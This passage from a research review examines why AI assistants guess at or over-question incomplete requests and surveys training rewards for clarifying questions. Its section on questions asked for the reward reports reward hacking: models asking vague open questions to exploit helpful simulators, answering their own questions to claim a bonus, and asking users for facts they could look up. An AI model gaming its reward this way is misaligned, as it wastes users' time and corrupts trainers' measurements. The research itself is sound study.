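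A stronger version of this explanation is that users don't value the questions assistants currently ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for a range of simulated users, gives it some support. When agents asked about a requirement the user had left out of an information-finding task, the final result met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30%). When the original request had included the same requirements, agents met them 61% of the time. Across attempts at the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse. Users might reasonably prefer a guess to answering questions like these. If annotators feel the same way, preference training passes that preference on to the model, so this explanation overlaps with the first one.

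The evidence that the turn-based interface is a direct cause is weaker. The interface was the same before and after Tong and colleagues trained their models, yet the scores moved by more than 40 points depending on the training problems. It also can't explain differences between models that people use in the same way. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. The interface could still matter indirectly, because taking turns makes it natural for annotators to judge one reply at a time, the practice Zhang and colleagues blame.

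Instructions have a large and immediate effect on whether models ask questions or notice missing information. On tasks where the agent had to change something, agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked a question in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first and in 16% when the user told them to act. Most of the questions in the first group only asked for confirmation, so the figures show obedience more than good judgement. *Pause or Fabricate* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that warning Qwen2.5-1.5B about missing information raised the share of incomplete problems it identified from 4.6% to 45.7%.

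A product's standing instructions could therefore account for much of what a particular user sees. They can't be the whole cause, because Qwen3-4B guessed about the payphone with no instruction to act. None of these studies has removed a line such as "bias for action" from a commercial assistant's instructions and measured the difference. The company that owns the assistant could easily run that experiment.

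Telling a model to ask more questions also doesn't ensure that it asks good ones. In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and use follow-up questions. Its follow-ups rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, about 50% more than the human supporters asked. It rarely asked for clarification, and the timing of those requests matched the humans' slightly less often than chance would predict.

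### The models that ask too much

Some of the models that developers have trained hardest for automated work ask too many questions, even though such training should produce models that hardly ever ask. GPT-5.2 over-asked in 38% of the attempts that Pu and colleagues judged. The agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked 609 questions, of which 53% were about something the user had already stated, 23% were unrelated to any requirement, and only 24% were about something the user had left out.

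*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) gives a conversation credit for reaching the right intent and subtracts a penalty for the turns it took. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, often succeeded but took so many turns that its overall reward was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning training, was close to the best possible policy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. These results fit poorly with any simple account in which newer kinds of training make models ask fewer questions.

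Developers may have noticed the problem and overcorrected. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing, also penalizes them for declining answerable ones, to keep them from becoming underconfident. A developer who rewards an agent for asking questions without penalizing useless ones could end up with an agent that asks too many. Since the leading companies don't publish their full rewards, outsiders can't check whether this happened with GPT-5.2.

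The argument may also be slightly wrong about the damage. A model trained without users gets no information about which questions are worth asking. It may end up guessing, or other training and instructions may push it to ask a lot, but in both cases it has had no practice in telling an unfinished request from a finished one. In the paired-message test, its d′ would be low whatever its threshold for acting. This would fit well with the finding that 53% of questions were about things the user had already said.

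This version of the argument seems more plausible than the original, but it is harder to disprove because it fits both a model that asks too little and one that asks too much. Testing it requires measuring the threshold and d′ separately in an experiment that controls the training.

### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could take a model that has already been through imitation and preference training, make two copies, and train both with reinforcement learning on the same kinds of coding and office tasks, using the same amount of computation.

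The first copy trains on tasks with complete instructions, an automatic check and no user. The second gets the same tasks, but half of them lack something important, which a simulated user supplies if the model asks. The second copy also gets a small penalty for each needless question. Both copies and the original model then receive the paired finished and unfinished messages described earlier, with no standing instructions and no tools. None of these messages should resemble the training tasks.

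Qiu and colleagues have already built much of the second copy's training for maths problems. Half of their problems are complete, the reward for noticing a gap halves with each turn the model delays, and the model loses points for needless requests for clarification. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to identify 90.8% of incomplete problems. However, it only had to write "insufficient information" to receive the missing sentence, so it never had to work out what to ask. In the deciding experiment, the simulated user should answer only the question the model asks.

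Only one of the two copies has a user and incomplete tasks, so if they behave differently after training, either could be the reason. A third copy, trained on the incomplete tasks with nobody to answer its questions, would separate the two effects. This copy should learn to guess more than the others, because guessing is the only way it can succeed.

| Result on the unfinished messages | What it would suggest |
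|---|---|
| The copy without a user acts more often than the original model, and the copy with a user acts less often | The argument is right about the cause, and the habit carries over to conversation |
| Neither copy differs much from the original, which already acts on most of them | The habit came from earlier training |
| The copy without a user guesses more on coding tasks but not on these messages | Training rewards early commitment, but the habit doesn't carry over |
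| Both copies act more often than the original | Something the runs share is responsible, such as practice at finishing tasks |
| The copies act equally often, but the one with a user has a higher d′ | A user in training teaches the model when to act, without changing how often |

If the original model already acts on nearly every half-formed request, we won't be able to detect an increase. In that case, testing a version saved before preference training would show whether that stage caused the behavior and would also settle the disagreement between the 2023 study and *AbstentionBench*.

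If both copies get equal computation, the copy with a user will get through fewer tasks, because a conversation takes more computation than a single attempt, and it may end up less capable. The comparison should therefore include versions of the two copies, saved during training, that do equally well on complete tasks. Training also has to run for long enough. Tong and colleagues found that their models learned to abstain quickly but learned to ask questions more gradually, so a short run might only teach a model to say that it can't help.

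If the copy with a user failed, that wouldn't prove that users are irrelevant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained one version of a model with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones. Both versions benefited greatly from asking when they had to ask a fixed number of questions. When they were free to stop, the version trained with patient users got about 1.9 fewer answers, and the one trained with impatient users got about 4.8 fewer. Both had learned from training with a user how to use answers, but not to seek enough of them.

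The simulated user will also affect the scores. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), which trains agents with simulated users, one agent's proactivity score ranged from about 75 to 89 depending on which model played the user. This is a good reason for people to write the final messages, as the earlier test requires.

If one copy of the model acted on 60% of 400 unfinished messages and another acted on 50%, the difference would be nearly three standard errors, so it would be unlikely to result from the chance selection of messages. But two training runs with identical settings can also produce different habits, so each copy needs to be trained several times.

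A university could easily run a small version of this comparison. Shi and colleagues trained a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters for 200 steps in about 150 hours of GPU time, which is less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Agent tasks take longer than maths problems, though, and a small model might not behave like a leading one. The companies that train the leading models could run the same comparison on a model they already plan to train.

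## Training a model to ask a useful question

Developers can try to teach a model to ask about half-formed requests before anyone knows why it acts on them too soon. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), an early method, trained a model to imitate its own most successful questions. For each task, Mistral 7B held ten conversations in which it questioned a simulated person with a hidden biography. GPT-4, which could see the biography, wrote an ideal answer for that person. The researchers then trained the model on the conversation that made this answer most likely. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. The training had to include answers as well as questions, because a version trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and just kept asking.

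### What a reply is worth

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a model's question according to how much the user's reply helps. In one example, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table from the company's accounts has figures for 2018 and 2019. The model can ask a question or answer straight away. GPT-4o plays the user, with access to the intended year, 2019.

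To score a question, a frozen copy of the starting model, which doesn't change during training, calculates how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation, and again with the reply deleted:

gain = ln [P(correct answer, with the reply) / P(correct answer, without the reply)]

Suppose the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the user says 2019, which raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain in log probability is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model instead asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the original question, the probability stays at 0.2 and the gain is zero.

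The method, called CIGAsk, limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. With invented probabilities, that gives:

| Probability of the correct answer | Gain | After the limits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 → 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 → 0.05 | −1.39 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 0.01 → 0.8 | 4.38 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 → 0.04 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.42 |

The last row earns as much as the first, although the correct answer is still very unlikely, because the formula only considers the ratio.

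The model makes five attempts at each request, and training compares the questions from those attempts. Training can therefore discourage a question that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 if the model's other questions did better. The comparison also makes the factor of 0.3 mostly irrelevant, since multiplying every gain by the same number doesn't change their relative sizes.

Li and colleagues got better results with a frozen scorer than when they let the model in training score its own questions. With the frozen scorer, the model's answers scored 79.5 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones, and it asked a question in response to 87% of ambiguous requests. When the model scored its own questions, those figures were 60.7 and 23%.

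### Teaching it when to ask

A model that never asks a question never earns a gain, so the gain can't teach it to start. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus at the end of the conversation, based on whether the people who built the dataset labelled the request ambiguous:

| Request | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request is ambiguous with probability m, asking earns 0.3m − 0.3(1 − m) on average, and not asking earns −0.3m. Counting only the bonus, asking is better whenever m is above one third, so it can be better even when the request is probably clear.

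The main experiment used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, with 15,087 questions for training and 1,952 for testing. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, was first trained to imitate about 1,300 example conversations.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
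| Prompted to choose whether to ask | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, neither signal | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Gain only | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Gain and bonus | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Adding the bonus to the gain made the model ask more often and also helped it tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, raising d′, a measure of that ability, from 0.85 to 1.78. The gain mainly improved the questions. When the model asked a question, its answers scored 76.8 with both signals and 70.0 with the bonus alone.

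Most requests are clear, so asking about 26.0% of the clear ones produces many unnecessary questions. Out of 100 requests, Qwen would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about 60% of the users it questioned would have nothing to clarify. The same training made another model, Gemma-2-9B, ask about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. The method evidently doesn't always cause over-asking, but each figure comes from a single training run, so it's hard to say why Qwen did it.

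Li and colleagues also tested Qwen on ordinary trivia questions from two other collections. When it had to answer directly, it scored slightly higher than before training (56.2 against 54.0, and 25.9 against 25.1). When it could either answer or ask a question, it asked one in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases. So the training didn't damage its ability to answer, though the direct-answer scores don't reflect the inconvenience of those extra questions.

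The results depend on a competent simulated user. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user, the answer score fell to 67.7. In one case the intended period was the first to the second quarter, but the simulator replied "Fiscal Year 2019". A reply like that can lead training to penalize the model for asking a good question.

### Judging the question itself

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade each question, so training doesn't require a known answer. The assistant writes its private reasoning in one marked section and its question in another, so the training program can find the question and reward it separately. The assistant earns up to one point for using the sections correctly, plus the grading model's score for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity, but nothing for completing the task.

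The training data is about 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks like booking hotels and trains, with ambiguities added on purpose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 25.6% of tasks before training and 46.2% afterwards, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Training the model to imitate the conversations instead raised its completion rate only to 28.8%.

DPO did almost as well, at 45.7%, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Its training data paired successful conversations that included questions with failed ones that didn't. Most of the improvement may therefore come from learning that asking is better than not asking, and little from the judge's grades.

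The reported success rates don't separate complete requests from incomplete ones, so they can't show whether the model learned to ask needlessly. It may have, because the reward gives only partial format credit for reasoning without a question and, as Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge, does nothing to discourage unnecessary questions. Late in training, the model's reasoning included "I should confirm the user's current travel plans". They count this as progress, but a model that asks too much might write the same thing. The shorter conversations are some evidence against severe over-asking.

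A judge can easily prefer a question that only sounds helpful to one that is actually helpful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's grades with a reward similar to CIGAsk's gain. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions for a customer-service agent, using only tasks from an online shop.

| Who asks the questions | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed |
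|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Model trained on a judge's grades | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Model trained on the gain | 18.3% | 17.3% |

The two rewards worked equally well on the shop tasks, but the judge's reward made the agent worse on airline tasks, which it hadn't trained on. The drop was only about three tasks out of 50, and the agent was weak, completing 16% of airline tasks even with full instructions. Still, the result is a reason for caution about SpeakRL, because Acikgoz and colleagues drew their training and test conversations from the same collection.

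### Credit for an honest response

Tong and colleagues, whose training reversed their models' habit of guessing, reward several honest ways of dealing with missing information, not just asking. They made 120,000 incomplete problems by mapping how each fact in a complete problem contributes to the answer, then removing or changing a fact the answer depends on.

In one problem, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest. She gains 5 points for each right answer, loses 2 for each wrong one, and scores 29, so she must have got seven right. The altered version doesn't mention how many points an answer is worth. The responses below are invented, but the rewards and test scores are the real ones:

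| Response | Reward in training | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| "How many points does she gain or lose for each answer?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| "If she gains a and loses b, she got (29 + 10b) / (a + b) right." | 0.6 | 75 |
| "There isn't enough information to say." | 0.3 | 50 |
| "Assuming she gains 5 and loses 2, she got seven right." | −0.3 | 25 |
| "She got seven right." | −1.0 | 0 |

In the last column, Qwen3-8B scored 51.73 after training with graded rewards, just above the 50 that a model would score by declining to answer every question. Training that rewarded only "I don't know" reached 48.72. The graded rewards had a clearer advantage on Qwen3-14B, with 57.20 against 49.43. The test favours this method because it uses the same scale as the training.

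Qwen3-8B lost little accuracy on complete problems. It scored 91.50% on school maths, compared with 93.85% for a version trained only on complete problems, and 64.16% on AIME, compared with 64.58%. The two versions tied on LiveBench, a broader set of tests.

The way this training ranks responses suits maths better than everyday work. It would penalise an assistant for writing "I've assumed nobody is owed a refund" above a draft, though making and stating such an assumption is often sensible. Each exchange also ends when the model asks its question, so the model never learns how useful an answer would be or practises using one.

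### Pausing and then finishing

Qiu and colleagues, whose method supplies the missing sentence once the model pauses, also reward it for then solving the problem. If the basic rewards for noticing a gap and for a correct answer are both 1, an incomplete problem earns

0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0),

where n is the number of turns before the model pauses. It earns 1.0 for pausing immediately and then getting the answer right, 0.85 if it guesses once before pausing, and 0.3 if it pauses immediately but gets the answer wrong. On a complete problem, it earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 2 for asking needlessly.

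The problems come from two collections of maths problems, with one number-bearing sentence removed from half of them. The table shows how many incomplete school problems two of the models solved:

| Model | Before training | With a warning that facts may be missing | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 72.8% |

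The training was much less necessary for the newer model, because a warning in its prompt provided about four fifths of the improvement. It is therefore worth trying a prompt before paying for a training run.

The models also improved on complete problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 52.0% on school maths before this training and 69.7% after it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for gaps made its reasoning more careful, but practice seems a simpler explanation, because half the training problems were complete. Tong and colleagues' 8B model also improved, from 83.69% to 91.50%. It appears to have lost ability only when compared with a model trained only on complete problems.

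### Whether to reward the question or the result

If a trainer rewards only the result, a good question followed by a careless calculation earns no more reward than a useless question. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without the gain, keeping the bonus and the reward for a correct answer. The model still asked questions about as often, but its answers after asking scored close to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only about 7 points without the gain, so smaller models may need more help to connect a question with its benefit.

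Waiting for the result can also be too expensive. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions about a bug report before a coding agent starts work. Rewarding the result would have required a coding run of up to 30 steps for every set of questions the model tried. They instead scored the questions on whether they

- avoided repeating what the report already said,
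- were specific to that bug,
- had an answer in the full version of the report, and
- asked for the kind of information that had most helped agents in earlier runs.

The agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs without questions, 36.8% with the trained model's questions and 41.6% with the full report. It fixed about as many with GPT-5's questions (35.6%) as with the trained model's, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 per bug, compared with 3.0 for the trained model. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the score for whether a question had an answer, the agent fixed 24.4%, only slightly more than without questions.

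Even the final model has room to improve. Only about 37% of its questions had answers in the full report that the shortened one lacked, so a user would face nearly two useless questions for each useful one. (A real user might know things that the full report doesn't contain.)

Rewarding both the question and the result seems best. Rewarding the result keeps the model from collecting information it never uses, and scoring the question helps it learn which part of a long conversation was useful.

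### What a question should cost

The methods differ widely in how sure a model should be before it asks. Under CIGAsk's bonus, a one-in-three chance that the request is ambiguous is enough. In Qiu and colleagues' training, a model that pauses first earns 1 if the problem is incomplete and −1 if it is complete. A model that guesses first and pauses only after being corrected earns 0.85 if the problem is incomplete and 1 if it is complete, provided it eventually solves the complete ones. If it always does, pausing first is better only when the model is more than 93% sure that something is missing.

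Neither figure comes from asking users how much a question bothers them. The 93% figure works fairly well for school maths, where a missing number is easy to spot and the training program always rejects a premature answer. For requests like the newsletter note, where the user may not catch a wrong guess, a trainer should derive the figure from the rule for when to ask.

The reward also needs to penalize extra questions. CIGAsk's bonus is the same whether the model asks one question or three. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives 0.8 for a question that covers at least one missing detail and 1.0 for a question that covers them all. If a trainer added up the rewards from each turn, two narrow questions would earn 1.6 and one thorough question 1.0, so the model would learn to drag out the conversation.

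A penalty can discourage questions only if a response without a question avoids it, so penalizing every turn may have no effect. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), in which AI agents question one another, deducts 0.05 each time an agent speaks. Training compares several possible responses at the same point, and all of them lose the same 0.05, so the deduction doesn't change which one scores highest.

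### How many complete requests to include

Tong and colleagues varied the share of incomplete problems in a short training run on 10,000 examples:

| Share incomplete | Missing-premise score | School maths | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49% | 63.33% |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14% | 60.83% |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10% | 52.56% |

They chose 30% as a compromise. Part of the loss at 50% is probably because the model was trained on fewer complete problems. But its school maths score fell from an initial 83.69% to 82.10%, so it may also have begun to treat complete problems as incomplete.

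The right share for a real assistant depends on how many unfinished requests its users send. The two kinds of request should also match in length and tone, as in the paired-message test, or the model can earn its reward from those cues alone.

### Questions asked for the reward

Training rewards vague questions if the simulated user is too helpful. When the assistant asks "Could you tell me more?" and the simulator gives every detail it has, the correct answer becomes much more likely, so the vague question is credited with a large gain. *InfoPO* (2026) calls this "open-question reward hacking". Deng et al. and Li et al. both guard against it with a strict simulator. In CIGAsk, the simulated user answers in under 20 words, gives only the one detail the assistant asked for, and pushes back if the question is vague.

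The remedy has a drawback. Open questions can help someone who is still deciding, and a strict simulator teaches the assistant to avoid them.

Some models earn the bonus for asking without really asking. In the version of CIGAsk without the bonus, about twice as many question turns failed, often because the model answered its own question without waiting. Li and colleagues deduct 0.3 for malformed questions.

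Models can also earn a reward by asking for something they could look up. Suppose the newsletter's start date is in a calendar the assistant can open. If the assistant asks the user instead and the user replies "March", the probability of the correct answer rises as much as it would have if the assistant had checked the calendar, so the assistant gets the full reward for interrupting the user unnecessarily.

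The existing safeguards cover only part of this problem, because they deal with information the model already has, not information it would have to find. The score for repetition keeps Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model from asking which exit code a build returned when the bug report has already stated it. In the multi-agent study, an agent loses 0.10 for requesting something in its own briefing. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) trains a model whose questions go to a document search, so they don't take up anyone's time. A trainer could combine the two ideas by letting the assistant search first, then scoring each question by how much the user's reply adds to what the search found, so that a question about the calendar would earn nothing.

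### The user has to hold an answer

All of these methods assume that the user already knows the answer. Andukuri and colleagues wrote a biography for each simulated person, and Acikgoz and colleagues gave each simulated customer a booking to make. Tong and colleagues removed a known fact from a complete problem, as did Qiu and colleagues. CIGAsk needs a known correct answer to calculate its reward.

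The newsletter editor who is wondering about going monthly has no such answer. If a trainer wrote one anyway, such as "monthly, starting in March", the reward would favour the wrong questions. Asking "Which month would you like to start?" would get the reply "March" and a large reward. Asking "What's making you think about it?" might get the reply "I'm tired of the weekly deadline" and little reward, because that reply fits a shorter weekly issue just as well as a monthly one.

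Qiu and colleagues come closest to testing an undecided user. In one check, the model asks for the missing fact, the simulated user gives a reply like "I don't know", and the model should then stop instead of inventing a number. Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from 62.5% to 86.7%. Stopping is the right response to a maths problem that nobody can complete, but it would leave the editor no closer to a decision. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that in many open-ended tasks the missing pieces are "subjective goals and trade-offs", and their training has no way to reward an assistant for helping someone work those out.

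## Training on whole conversations

Trainers don't have to define what makes a good question if they let the conversation continue and score how it ends. Suppose a user writes "Draft the note telling subscribers we're going monthly" and forgets to mention refunds. The assistant could reply with a finished note or ask "Is anyone owed money back?" A judge who sees only these two replies will probably prefer the note. But if a simulated user continues both conversations, the note leads to a complaint and a second draft, while the question leads to a correct first draft.

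The trainer then scores each reply by how its conversation turned out, so the question scores higher than the note. If the user had mentioned the refunds at the start, the note would score higher, because the question would only have delayed it. The assistant can therefore learn when to ask without anyone writing a rule for it.

### Looking one question ahead

Zhang and colleagues look one question ahead, basing preferences on the answers that users eventually get. Their data consists of short factual questions that different people answered differently, and each answer represents one simulated user. They score both clarifying questions and direct answers by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If two users ask about football and mean different sports, a direct answer can satisfy only one and scores at most 0.5, while a good clarifying question can score 1. The direct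 answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions.

A Llama 3 model that had learned to ask questions by imitation scored 31.5 out of 100 for overlap with the right answers. Further training with an ordinary reward model, which judges single replies, left the score at 30.9. Training on the later answers raised it to 36.5.

Some of that gain may come from hints in the replies of GPT-4, which played the user and knew the answer. On questions with only one accepted answer, where there was nothing to clarify, the trained model still scored 42.9 after asking, compared with 31.2 for a model that answered directly. The researchers threw out any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating the answer.

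The method taught less about when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from choosing at random.

### Looking several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations and to open-ended work such as writing. For a reply m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g, their "multiturn-aware reward" is

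MR(m | h, g) = the average of R(h, m, future | g) over simulated futures.

R scores the whole conversation:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score.

The task score might be whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes length, and λ sets how steeply. The judge is a language model that rates, from 0 to 1, qualities such as how engaging the assistant is. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. To save money, the simulation runs only two turns ahead, three times for each reply.

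In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. An untrained model wrote it at once and added unrequested steps, such as converting the text to lower case. The trained model first asked which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. A helpfulness judge who saw only the first reply from each model preferred the answer with the unrequested steps because it looked more complete.

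As an example with invented numbers, let λ = 0.0005. If the early code fails (0) after 1,600 tokens (−0.8) and the judge gives a score of 0.3, the total is −0.5. If asking the question leads to working code (1) after 1,000 tokens (−0.5) and the judge gives a score of 0.8, the total is 1.3, so training favours asking the question.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on three kinds of task and compared it with the same model given a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions.

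| Model | Similarity to the target document | Code that passes its tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline 18.5% gain in task performance is a relative improvement over the prompted model. In absolute terms, training added about two points on documents and code and four on maths. Interactivity scores rose much more, from 62 to 92 on documents, but the rise is less informative because training had rewarded a similar score.

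The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a reading test it had never seen. It did so on 52.8% of ambiguous questions and 27.7% of clear ones, up from 16.3% and 9.6% before training. Under the usual assumptions, d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds apart, rose from 0.32 to 0.66. This brought the small model close to GPT-4o's d′ of 0.69, though it asked far more often than GPT-4o did.

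### What people thought of it

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Participants first answered a few short questions about their topic, so they began with only a rough idea. Each then worked with one of the three assistants, without knowing which.

Among the trained assistant's users, 56.9% gave its documents a score of 9 to 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The reported 17.6% increase in satisfaction seems to be the difference between these figures in percentage points. They also finished 10.4% faster than people using the original model and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted one. One user said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over".

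These participants were more like the newsletter editor than users in most studies are, since they had a topic but no plan. One praised the trained assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another complained about being asked for information they had already given. However, the study required everyone to continue for at least eight turns. This favours an assistant that is pleasant to talk to at length, and the study can't show whether people would have chosen to talk for that long.

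The simulated user in training was less like the editor. It could see a finished article that it was supposed to want, and its instructions told it to make vague requests early on to save effort. It was therefore withholding details rather than still deciding what it wanted. The task score measured how closely the assistant's document matched the article, so an assistant that helped the user find a better idea would have scored lower.

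### Training with users who run out of patience

Real users often stop answering before the assistant has finished asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, an October 2026 study, includes this behavior in training. Each task starts from a detailed description of a photograph. A model splits the description into separate details, hides 1 to 15 of them, and rewrites the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks one question at a time and then writes its best guess at the full description the user wants.

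The reward is the share of the missing information that ends up in that description, which the researchers call recovered utility:

u = Σ wᵢχᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the hidden details.

Here χᵢ is 1 if the description includes detail i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the detail's importance. All details had equal weight in training, so if the hidden details were a red car, a cat, a wet road and evening light, and the assistant recovered three of them, it earned 0.75.

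The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training compares every attempt j with the group's average:

Aⱼ = uⱼ − (u₁ + … + u₃₂) / 32.

This number is the attempt's advantage. If the average is 0.5, an attempt that earns 0.75 has an advantage of 0.25, and training makes its choices more likely. Subtracting the average removes most of the credit for easy guesses. If the request mentions a beach, nearly every attempt will include sand, so the sand raises the average as much as it raises each score. The advantage is a blunt signal, though. It applies equally to everything the assistant wrote during an attempt, so a pointless question in a successful conversation gets as much encouragement as a useful one. (A reward for each question avoids this.)

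The researchers trained one version with a patient user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient user, whose patience p followed

P(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5,

where B is the number of questions the assistant may ask. If B is ten, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth answer. All 32 attempts at a request faced the same patience, so none of them did better just because it had a more willing user.

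The table shows the average share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests. Two of the figures for the untrained model are approximate because they are calculated from the reported gains.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | No questions | Patient user, set number of questions | Impatient user, set number | Impatient user, assistant may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% | about 28% | about 13% |
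| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% | 57.7% |

Training barely improved the assistant's guesses when it couldn't ask anything, so nearly all of the gain came from better use of the conversation.

Training with impatient users did not help, even when the test user was also impatient. The researchers had thought it might teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but the reward did little to encourage this because every hidden detail was worth the same. Using the importance weights would hardly have changed this, since the weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.985 or higher.

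Both trained versions asked too few questions when they were free to stop, and the training set-up may explain why. In training, the assistant always asked one question for each hidden detail unless the user stopped first. It never practised deciding when it knew enough, so the reward could not improve that decision.

### Whether the skill transferred to people

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* also tested the version trained with patient users with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this six times, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

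| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the final image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches after answering fewer questions, which is good evidence that practice with simulated users can carry over to real ones. But each question took more reading and writing, because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The similarity score is a computer's comparison of two images, so it doesn't measure how much better the pictures looked to the participants.

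Both assistants asked a question every turn until the person stopped them, so the experiment didn't test their ability to choose when to ask. The participants also had a fixed target, since they could look at the photograph throughout. The researchers acknowledge that people who delegate work may have uncertain or changing preferences.

### Rewarding early progress and easy questions

*UserRL* deals with a different problem. A useful question may earn no reward when the assistant asks it. In one of its eight environments, the assistant has to guess what the user is thinking of. Asking "Is it an event?" narrows the possibilities but scores zero, because only the right guess earns a reward. When the researchers trained on each turn's own reward, most turns earned no reward and training collapsed.

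They instead gave every turn in a conversation equal credit and scored the conversation as

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward on the first turn and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ were 0.9, a correct guess would be worth 0.81 on the third turn and 0.59 on the sixth. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.565 across the environments after training with this score and 0.508 after training with a plain sum. Giving different turns different amounts of credit made less difference.

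The discount is a sensible way to discourage an assistant from taking too long over a guessing game. It could do harm when a user is thinking aloud, because it rewards an immediate answer more than a better one given after the user has had time to think.

The agents also did better with real people than with the simulator. In the guessing game, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 with GPT-4o as the user and 0.78 with people. The people tended to volunteer hints when the simulator would only have said "yes" or "no". The test had just five participants, though, and people playing a cooperative game are probably more forthcoming than people at work.

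*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* adds the user's effort to the reward. Its agents earn credit for completing the task, asking questions that are easy to answer, and following the user's preferences about how to interact. They beat strong models, including GPT-5, by an average of 16.7 points on software and web-research tasks. Penalizing a question by the effort it takes to answer is closer to the cost c in the rule for when to ask than a flat penalty is, because "Which month?" takes a second to answer and "What are your goals for the newsletter?" could take hours.

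*MIMESIS* (2026) gets more detailed feedback from the simulated user. Its simulator produces private thoughts and reactions as well as messages, and the training system turns these into coaching notes on individual replies. The agent learns from the notes during training but afterwards sees only the conversation, as it would with a real person.

### Learning from the complete request

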